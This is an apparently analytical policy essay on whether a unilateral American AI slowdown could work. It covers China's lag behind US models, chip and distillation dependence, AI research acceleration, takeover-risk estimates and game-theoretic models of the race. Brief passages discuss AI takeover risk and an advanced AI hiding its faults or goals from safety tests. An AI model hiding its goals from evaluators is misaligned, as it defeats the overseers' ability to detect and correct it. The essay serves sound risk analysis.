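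The objections that China will refuse a deal and that it will cheat on one also have different implications, though people often raise them together. If China would refuse, the United States would lose little beyond some diplomatic effort by proposing a deal, because nothing obliges it to slow down until China agrees. If China would sign and then cheat, a deal could be much worse than none, since the United States might hold back for years while a covert project caught up. The risk of cheating is a reason to insist on good verification, and to walk away without it, but not a reason to avoid proposing a deal.

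A small chance of success can also be worth a lot of effort when the stakes are this high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, a deal would halve that risk, and a serious attempt to get one has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The attempt then reduces the risk by one percentage point. With a little over eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives. The attempt would be worthwhile unless it required very large sacrifices or carried a serious risk of its own.

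Seeking an agreement is less worthwhile if the attempt includes a long unilateral American slowdown to win China's trust. China might use the time to catch up without agreeing to a deal, and the United States would then have given up its lead for nothing. A short slowdown with a fixed end would limit that loss. Talks alone would avoid it, though China might take them less seriously.

Pessimism about a deal can also help prevent one. Johnson expects China to take advantage of an American slowdown, while Ma expects American companies to keep going whatever they say. If both governments act on these expectations, neither slows down, and each can point to the other as proof that it was right. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat those countries, a remark that applies just as well to Ma.

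The pessimists have a good case against a decade-long slowdown by the United States alone, and against any plan that depends on China signing an agreement and has no fallback. The remaining disagreement is about what to fear. Someone who expects AI companies to keep control of their systems, and who mainly fears Chinese power, can reasonably prefer racing when no deal is available. That reasoning doesn't work for someone who expects the race to end in a loss of control, because the lack of a deal doesn't make racing safer. For that person, even a few extra months are worth having, and the best course without a deal is to go as slowly as possible without letting China take the lead, at a pace that depends on how far behind China is.

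## How far behind China is, and how much it depends on American progress

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. About four to eight months of that is the current American lead, and the rest comes from China's dependence on American models and methods. Several groups have measured the lead, and the better measurements fit that range, but the evidence for the one-year figure is weaker.

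### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI compares the two countries on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, adjusted for each test's difficulty. For each day, it calculates how long it had been since an American model first beat the best Chinese model's score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. Every model at the top of the index was American. When the data ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

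Epoch also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the frontier American ones closed, so this is a fair guide to the gap between the countries. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

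In April, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of only about two months.

Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests. On problems from a 2024 university mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 96 percent, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Good models get similar scores on an easy test, and developers can train for a published one, deliberately or by accident. CAISI committed to its list of nine tests before it saw the results, and developers could not look up two of them, so its estimate of eight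 months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

The gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to disappear in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying that China had caught up.

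Broader tests do not support this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates the gap on two indexes soon after Kimi K3's launch. Kimi K3 was one to three months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, based on a preliminary score. Moonshot had reported 35 test results of its own, but none on hacking and very few on mathematics.

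Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did this with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

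Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March and said that models from the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a "record-low" 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent, also the lowest on record. Six percent in June cannot be a record low if the gap was 2.7 percent in March, so these figures must come from different scales. They are also close to useless for deciding how long a slowdown could last, because a 3 percent gap could mean a lag of two weeks or a year, depending on the test.

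All of these comparisons use models that outsiders could test, but the frontier includes unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies may hold models back as well, though scaling01 thinks American safety testing takes longer and adds perhaps a month to the true gap.

The July figures are also out of date, because OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra in September. By late November, Ahmed (2026) had suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. Four to eight months still looks like a sensible range, but as of December the upper half seems more likely.

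### How long the same ground would take China

These gaps measure how long ago the United States was at China's current level. A government planning a slowdown needs to know how long China will take to reach the current American level, which could be quite different. For example, if American models have recently improved very fast, China may need eight months to make the progress they made in four.

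scaling01 estimates this forward-looking gap too. If Chinese progress continues on its trend, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027, about 9 to 11 months after Anthropic announced it. So if American companies had all stopped in April, they could have expected to keep the lead for most of a year. The uncertainty is large. For the trend across all Chinese companies, the 90 percent range runs to June 2027.

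Epoch's figures suggest the same thing. The four-month gap between open and closed models corresponds to 8 points on its index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and a follower improving at that rate would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

These projections assume that Chinese companies keep improving at the same rate, but that trend comes from years when they always had newer American models to copy. If a halt took that help away, they would take longer. The AI Futures Project's figure of about a year is therefore not far from the measured trend, since it requires Chinese progress to slow only somewhat without American progress.

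### The gap in chips

The American advantage is much larger in compute, though estimates of it vary too. Epoch's figures for May 2025 imply a ratio of about five to one, and Parrack's estimate from 2026 is about nine to one. Anthropic cites a study that puts it at about eleven to one, but only if the United States tightens its restrictions. The estimates have different dates and rest on different assumptions about export controls, and nobody can count smuggled chips very accurately.

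The gap is even wider in chips that China makes itself. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tight export controls, but the analysis omits chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so it may understate the American advantage.

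China has far more compute than Huawei's output suggests because its companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia alone. Stewart also reports Epoch research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

A country with a fifth or a tenth of the compute can stay within eight months of the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explained that a country can match its rival's best model and still be able to run far fewer copies. The article also expected Chinese models to equal American ones during 2025, but on Epoch's index they did not. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax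 and Zhipu combined, and that companies with little compute compensate partly by using it more efficiently.

Compute largely determines how fast Chinese companies could improve their models if they had nobody to copy. Parrack's estimate of research speeds implies that if Chinese and American models were equally good, a leading Chinese company would progress at a little over half the American speed. Yet China has roughly kept pace over the past three years. Either the estimate overstates the importance of chips, or Chinese companies have been getting a lot of help.

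### What China takes from American AI

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) splits China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part, built on Chinese compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, bought training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research assistants. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies could act against it.

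An American slowdown would remove only part of what the United States contributes to Chinese AI. China would keep its smuggled chips and the researchers who have moved home, and would lose only the chance to copy new, better American models and algorithms. Someone could therefore believe that half of China's AI strength comes from the United States and still expect China to continue at three-quarters of its present speed after an American halt.

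Chinese companies distil American models, which means they train their own models on the American models' output. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations doing this in increasingly sophisticated ways. Anthropic says that Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest its models' answers. It also cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who called distillation a shortcut that saves companies from building their own sources of training data.

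This is good evidence that distillation is common, but poor evidence of how much it helps. A company would distil even if it gained only a few weeks by doing so, since it costs so little. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* and concludes that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the reason for Kimi K3's success and "nothing close to the whole story". Kimi K3 was also an unusually large model, and its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so there was no sudden jump that only copying could explain. (The trend itself may owe a good deal to copying, of course.)

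Kimi K3's uneven abilities, however, suggest that it did learn from American models. A model trained mainly on American models' answers should be good at tasks those models will do for the public and worse at tasks they refuse. Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding but far behind in hacking, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. But Moonshot may not have trained Kimi K3 for hacking, which would produce the same pattern.

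scaling01 tried another approach and looked for the moment when Chinese progress became suspiciously fast. From about August to October 2025, the best Chinese companies began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Large-scale distillation could explain that. So could the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead, or that these were the two luckiest companies of many, and scaling01 does not think much of the method either.

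The essay *America First* points out that Chinese researchers pioneered several techniques now central to the design of American models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers were also building on Chinese open models. These are strong reasons to doubt that Chinese progress would stop without the United States, but weaker reasons to think it would continue at full speed, because even an inventive team can save a lot of time by knowing what already works elsewhere. *America First* itself concludes that slowing American AI would probably slow open models in the rest of the world.

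Theft of model weights would be worse than distillation, because the thief gets the whole model, including any abilities the company had not released. The weak security of American companies suggests that China might succeed if it tried, but it isn't evidence that China has done so. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide it. An estimate of how long the lead would last therefore has to assume that no theft occurs during that time.

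### A worked example

Suppose the leader slows down, which leaves the follower less to copy. Let *L* be the lead in months of progress at the former pace, and let *s* and *f* be the leader's and follower's new speeds as fractions of that pace. The gap shrinks by *f* − *s* each month, so the follower catches up after *L*/(*f* − *s*) months if *f* is greater than *s*, and never does otherwise.

Suppose that the lead is six months and that the follower goes at half speed without the leader's help. If the leader halts completely, the follower catches up after 6/0.5 = 12 months. If the leader continues at a quarter of its former speed, the follower needs 6/(0.5 − 0.25) = 24 months. The table shows the number of months for other values of *f*, with the same six-month lead.

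| Follower's speed (*f*) | Leader halts (*s* = 0) | Leader at quarter speed (*s* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 24 | never |

If Chinese companies innovate independently, *f* is near 1 and a halt can last only as long as the lead. If tighter chip controls push *f* down to a quarter, the same halt could last two years. The size of the lead matters just as much. With *f* at 0.5, doubling the lead from four months to eight doubles the possible halt from eight months to sixteen.

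The AI Futures Project does not give a value for *f*, but its estimates of a four-to-eight-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time imply that *f* is between one-third and two-thirds. Parrack's figure for research speed, which is based on compute alone, is within that range. It is encouraging that the two estimates are consistent, but both could be wrong in the same direction if chips matter less than Americans tend to think.

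A leader going at a quarter speed for the 24 months in the table still makes six months of progress, so the frontier is delayed by 18 months, not 24. That is longer than the 12-month delay from a full halt, which makes a gentle slowdown look like the better option.

Slowing the leader gently probably gains less delay than it first appears to, because a leader that keeps improving gives the follower something to copy, so *f* should be higher than it would be during a halt. Suppose that copying now supplies half the follower's progress, and that this contribution falls in proportion as the leader slows. With the leader at a quarter speed, *f* is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the follower catches up after 16 months. The leader has made four months of progress by then, so the delay is 12 months, the same as under a full halt. On this assumption, slowing gently only spreads the same delay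 over a longer period, though that might still be easier for companies to bear.

Chinese companies could also keep distilling existing American models during a halt. Under the AI Futures Project's version of a halt, American companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers. So *f* might stay close to 1 for the first few months and drop only as Chinese models approached the best American ones on sale. This is the best reason to think a year is too long. American companies could reduce the problem by blocking distillation better or keeping their strongest models off the market, but their customers would dislike either measure.

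### What would show how fast China is on its own

The clearest evidence would come from abilities that China has had little chance to copy. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the public models of similar strength have safeguards against hacking requests. If Chinese models match Mythos Preview's hacking skills by about March 2027, when the overall Chinese trend would reach its level, Chinese companies will probably have done so mostly through their own work, and *f* is closer to 1. If they match it in coding and mathematics but remain far behind in hacking, copying probably matters a great deal. This comparison would require hidden tests like PortBench, since a company could otherwise train its models for the test.

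The crackdown on distillation offers another test. If American companies succeed in shutting Chinese developers out and Chinese progress then slows, the size of the slowdown would show how much distillation had helped. But the United States tightened its chip rules the same autumn, so a slowdown could come from either change, though the chip rules would take longer to have an effect.

Researchers could also test directly how much distillation helps a model of a given size, by training two copies of it, one with answers from American models in its training data and one without. This would not measure the value of American algorithms or of knowing which research directions work, and these may matter more.

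Even a good estimate of *f* would soon be out of date, because Chinese companies are also automating their research. Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which researchers need for nearly every experiment. Better tools of this kind would raise *f* even if no new American model appeared. But automated researchers need chips, and China has fewer than the United States, so *f* could fall as AI does more of the research. A government would have to keep re-estimating *f* during a slowdown, mostly from the models that Chinese companies chose to release.

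## How much delay would be enough

If China would need about a year to catch up after the United States halted AI development, the United States could delay AI by about a year without an agreement. That year might be most of the time safety researchers need or a small fraction of it, depending on how fast AI automates its own development and how hard alignment is.

### Why a late delay is worth more

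Safety researchers need time with each new model before a stronger one replaces it. Suppose a team takes three months to work out how a model misbehaves and fix it. At the 2024 pace of progress, the model would still be near the frontier when they finished. If AI were improving ten times as fast, those three months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress, and the fix might not work on the newest models. An extra month is therefore most useful when capabilities are changing fastest. A late delay also lets researchers study and use stronger models, which is why Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023.

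By contrast, an early halt mostly adds time when the danger is still small. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. A halt in July would have given everyone a fairly safe year to prepare, but it would have used up much of the American lead.

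A lead saved for later may be stolen. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises the argument that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while American companies were still building it. Slowing down would then be too risky for those companies, even if they saw their own models going wrong. A year of delay is worth more if saved for later, but the United States can count on having it only if security improves first.

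### How fast AI research is speeding up

The AI Futures Project published a forecast in August that relied partly on how much AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest version, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making the companies' programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive once AI made them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

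Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. The team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030, assuming no deliberate slowdown. As an example, the AI Futures Project supposed that getting from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything would take another 1.5 years at full speed.

Much better evidence about the present pace came in November, after METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

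It is very uncertain how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR also measured progress only on well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

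Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If overall progress is twice as fast and compute is growing at the same rate as before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.

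Better algorithms come from both researchers' work and the compute for their experiments. If these matter equally and experiments have not sped up, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A twofold to threefold speed-up in algorithms would then mean that researchers are getting four to nine times as much done. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After allowing for this, Cotra estimates that researchers' work has sped up about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

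This makes Kokotajlo's August guess of a twofold speed-up look far too low. If his formula starts from tenfold instead, the gain only has to grow from 9 to 19, which takes between five and six months. The comparison is rough, since Cotra's figure covers all research work and Kokotajlo's covers only programming. But it shows how much these forecasts depend on a number nobody outside the companies can observe.

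The group revised its forecasts within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their methods give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

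The new dates warrant caution, as the old ones did, because less than three months earlier even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings imply. The group has not settled on what was wrong with its model and may have overcorrected.

### The case for slower automation

Several people who take automated research seriously still expect it to take longer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It also notes that changing one of those 33 could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The August forecast relied less on that parameter. METR's later findings at Anthropic make 2032 look late, but a few months of fast progress at one company do not rule out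 that date.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent. By this he means runaway progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, but the two agree that their probabilities are not hugely different and that even the lower one justifies having a plan.

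Specific problems might also make the acceleration fade. In the August forecast, Eli Lifland worried that a shortage of good training data would slow progress. Brendan Halstead thought that some research steps might have to happen one after another, however many AI workers a company has, and that AI's unreliability might limit how much work people could hand over to it. Companies must also train a new model before they benefit from most improvements, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

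In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accepted in August that companies were moving quickly towards automated research, but thought it less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. They favoured preparing for a slowdown now and imposing one only if AI crossed agreed danger thresholds. The METR assessment weakens the doubt about capabilities because, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It does much less to weaken the doubt about severe risks, because fast progress is dangerous only if safety work fails to keep up.

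Opinion has moved towards shorter timelines. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat under 50 percent chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027, and says that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when things take longer. Both criteria seem right, given how far the forecasts moved in three months.

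### What compute limits would do to the pace

The AI Futures Project modelled its limits on compute as if they began when the Automated Coder arrived. Companies would keep 5 percent of their compute for capability research, and the group assumed that by-products of safety research would add the equivalent of another 5 percent. The total would be 10 percent, compared with 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example.

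Cotra's simple formula gives a rough estimate. If only experiments lost compute, algorithms would improve at about two-fifths of their former speed. But automated researchers run on the same chips, and if their work shrank in proportion, the speed would fall to about a sixth. So a transition that would take 1.5 years at full speed would take about four to ten years. The formula ignores several things, including smaller training runs, which would slow progress further.

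Limits like these are therefore easily strong enough to cause a long delay, and competition from China is the only thing keeping the likely delay to about a year.

A fixed cap produces most of its delay early, while an age limit on the models used for AI research produces most of it late. A country that can delay for only a year therefore has a reason to prefer the age limit, provided its government trusts itself to keep the rule in place when the stakes are highest.

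### How long alignment might take

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make a disaster less likely. Kokotajlo is talking about solving the problem well enough to build superintelligence safely, which he told Rodriguez and Cox would probably take more than a year, and probably more than a decade for humans alone. These views don't necessarily conflict, since a year could make a disaster much less likely and still be far too short to solve the problem.

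Amodei and Kokotajlo disagree about how much researchers can learn from today's models. Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Kokotajlo worries most about faults that a clever AI would hide, and studying a model too weak to hide its faults may reveal little about one that can. Nobody has a way to settle this in advance. If Kokotajlo is right, passing every test during the extra year would be weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

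Christiano thinks that no current approach to alignment has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. In his account, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Plan A also relies on AI systems to do the research, but holds their capability fixed while they work.

If AI sped up safety research two- or threefold, as it may have sped up work on algorithms, a year of delay could therefore allow two or three years' worth of research at the old pace. But safety research may not speed up as much. The acceleration METR found was on tasks with clear answers, and it is easy to check whether a program runs faster. Checking whether an AI is honest is much harder, especially when another AI wrote the argument that it is. If safety research did speed up less, automation would widen the gap between what companies can build and what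 they can make safe, and a year of delay would close less of it.

### What the 75 and 40 percent figures mean

The AI Futures Project gave an example of what a slowdown by the United States alone might achieve. In it, the risk of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent with domestic limits that still kept the United States ahead of China.

The group expressed this as roughly 1 percent a month for each of three leading companies. Over 17 months, that makes 51 company-months. If each carries a 1 percent risk, the chance of a takeover is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40 percent.

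In the full-speed case, the same calculation spreads a 75 percent risk evenly over 18 months, which comes to about 2.5 percent per company per month. If a slowdown stretched the transition to 30 months but the monthly risk stayed at 2.5 percent, the total would rise to about 90 percent, because the companies would spend longer doing something equally dangerous. To bring the total down to 40 percent over those 30 months, each company would have to get its monthly risk below 0.6 percent.

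So the 1 percent ceiling fits a transition of about a year and a half, and a longer one would need a lower ceiling. Delay reduces the total risk only if companies use it to make each month much safer. The group also expects the actual risk to be lower early on and higher later, which is another reason to want the extra time near the end.

The figures of 75 percent, 40 percent and 1.5 years are all judgements rather than measurements, and doing arithmetic with them does not make them more reliable. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and stressed how uncertain it was. The 40 percent figure also depends on a well-run ceiling on risk, and the cruder limits that the group had come to prefer by late November might achieve less.

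Christiano's estimates are lower but still alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate of about 10 percent for takeover in the coming year alone. If domestic limits reduced the 50 percent risk in the same proportion as before, about 27 percent would remain. On either estimate, a slowdown by one country would remove much of the risk but leave far more than most people would accept.

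### When a year would be enough

Suppose safety researchers need a certain amount of time after the Automated Coder arrives, but dangerous AI would arrive before they finish if development continued at full speed. The time they would still need is the shortfall that a delay has to cover. The table uses invented figures to show how much of it one extra year would cover.

| Full-speed time until dangerous AI | Safety work needs 1 year | Safety work needs 2.5 years | Safety work needs 10 years |
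|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | All of it | Half | About a tenth |
| 18 months | No shortfall | All of it | About an eighth |
| 5 years | No shortfall | No shortfall | A fifth |

A one-year unilateral delay is enough if alignment is moderately hard and safety work needs no more than one extra year. The group's figure is 1.5 years at full speed, so safety work could take at most 2.5 years in total. Amodei's hopes and Kokotajlo's "more than a year" are consistent with this, but Kokotajlo's doubts about a decade are not.

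If safety work needs more time than that, the value of the year depends on whether partial progress reduces the risk. Better security, monitoring and methods for catching deception could each prevent some disasters, even without a complete solution. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is based on an assumption like this. But if a single unsolved problem, such as an AI that hides its goals, is enough to cause a takeover, a delay that covers a tenth of the shortfall would only postpone the disaster, unless someone used the time to arrange a longer delay.

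A year's delay also matters less when automation is slow, because researchers may have the time they need anyway. A halt would then use up the American lead before anyone needed it. This is the best argument for waiting until AI crosses danger thresholds before halting, as Fist and colleagues suggest. METR's findings have made that argument weaker than it was in August, because if research is speeding up this quickly, there could be little time to respond after AI crosses a threshold.

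The hardest case is fast automation combined with difficult alignment, where a year of delay is too little and there may be no time to negotiate for more. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 without a slowdown, and that avoiding catastrophe could require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommends pressuring the companies and California's state government, and also the federal government if there is a much worse incident than the Hugging Face intrusion. None of these routes depends on China. An agreement that takes two years to negotiate would come too late in this case, unless the United States had already slowed down on its own.

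## Whether rivals hold back without a treaty

A slowdown that began in the United States could last well beyond a year if China matched it, even if neither government promised anything. Matching of this kind could start within days, whereas a treaty might take years to negotiate. Whether China would hold back depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing and how dangerous it thinks racing is. The delays considered here range from several months to a few years.

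### The same race at three levels of risk

Suppose two countries each choose between racing and holding back. Winning is worth 10 to a country, sharing the benefits of careful development 7, racing side by side 5, and losing 2. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, so each value is multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. If both hold back, the risk is 5 percent and each country can expect 7 × 0.95 = 6.65. The table shows what each can expect if one or both race, for three guesses about how dangerous racing is.

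| Risk if one races / if both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Racing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| 50% / 60% | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 |
| 50% / 90% | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |

With risks of 20 and 40 percent, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 8 instead of 6.65 against a rival that holds back, and 3 instead of 1.6 against one that races. Both countries therefore race and get 3, although each would get 6.65 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking it. An agreement would need enforcement strong enough to make cheating worth less than 6.65.

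With risks of 50 and 60 percent, each country does best by matching the other. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 6.65 and racing is worth 5, but if the rival races, holding back is worth 1 and racing is worth 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Here a country needs assurance that its rival will hold back more than it needs enforcement, and perhaps not much assurance. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 6.65*q* + (1 − *q*) and racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above about 38 percent.

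A visible first move could provide that assurance. If China saw the United States hold back, it would hold back too, because its payoff would be 6.65 for holding back and 5 for not doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would respond to the same American move by not holding back, because its payoff would then be 8.

With risks of 50 and 90 percent, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because holding back yields 1 and racing yields 0.5. Each government would therefore stop out of self-interest, so no agreement is necessary.

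So a high risk isn't enough to make a country stop alone. It also matters how much danger the country's own racing would add, and if one reckless project would probably kill everyone anyway, a second adds little. In this example, if its rival is holding back, a country does the same when racing alone would create a risk of catastrophe above about 34 percent. If its rival is racing, the country holds back only when joining in would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than 60 percent, for instance from 50 percent to below 20 percent.

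These values are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. If losing were worth 0 instead of 2, because the loser expected conquest, no risk short of certainty would make a country hold back against a rival that was racing.

### Which game the governments are in

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), like some other papers, rejects the prisoner's dilemma. It calls the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because racing to superintelligence is so dangerous. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. But the formula leaves out catastrophe, which makes the prisoner's dilemma close to an assumption of the model.

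A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how high the risk must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. It sets the value of nobody building superintelligence at zero. A country that builds alone gains *W* if all goes well and loses *D* if the AI kills everyone. Building alone is then worse than a mutual pause once the risk of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. In the earlier example the threshold was about 34 percent, because catastrophe was only about twice as bad as winning was good. Compared with the 6.65 from mutual restraint, winning gained 3.35 and catastrophe lost 6.65.

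One reader of the post pointed out that leaders may not value these outcomes as their countries do. An ageing leader might accept a risk that would be terrible for everyone else, because superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely. The author replied that government decision-makers mostly aren't thinking about life extension. That may change if they take superintelligence seriously.

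Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND found a similar split between the two games. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The prize is AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, and that being first is worth 10 more than being second. Accelerating is then worth an extra 3. If the shared harm from the added danger is below 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 3, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing.

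In their model, restraint is never the best response to a rival that is racing, because they assume that one accelerating country does all the damage and a second adds none, a simplification they acknowledge. The forum post similarly assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and its author notes that dropping this assumption would make unconditional restraint possible at high levels of risk. Whether a country makes itself safer by holding back therefore depends on whether each additional superintelligence adds danger or the first one determines the outcome.

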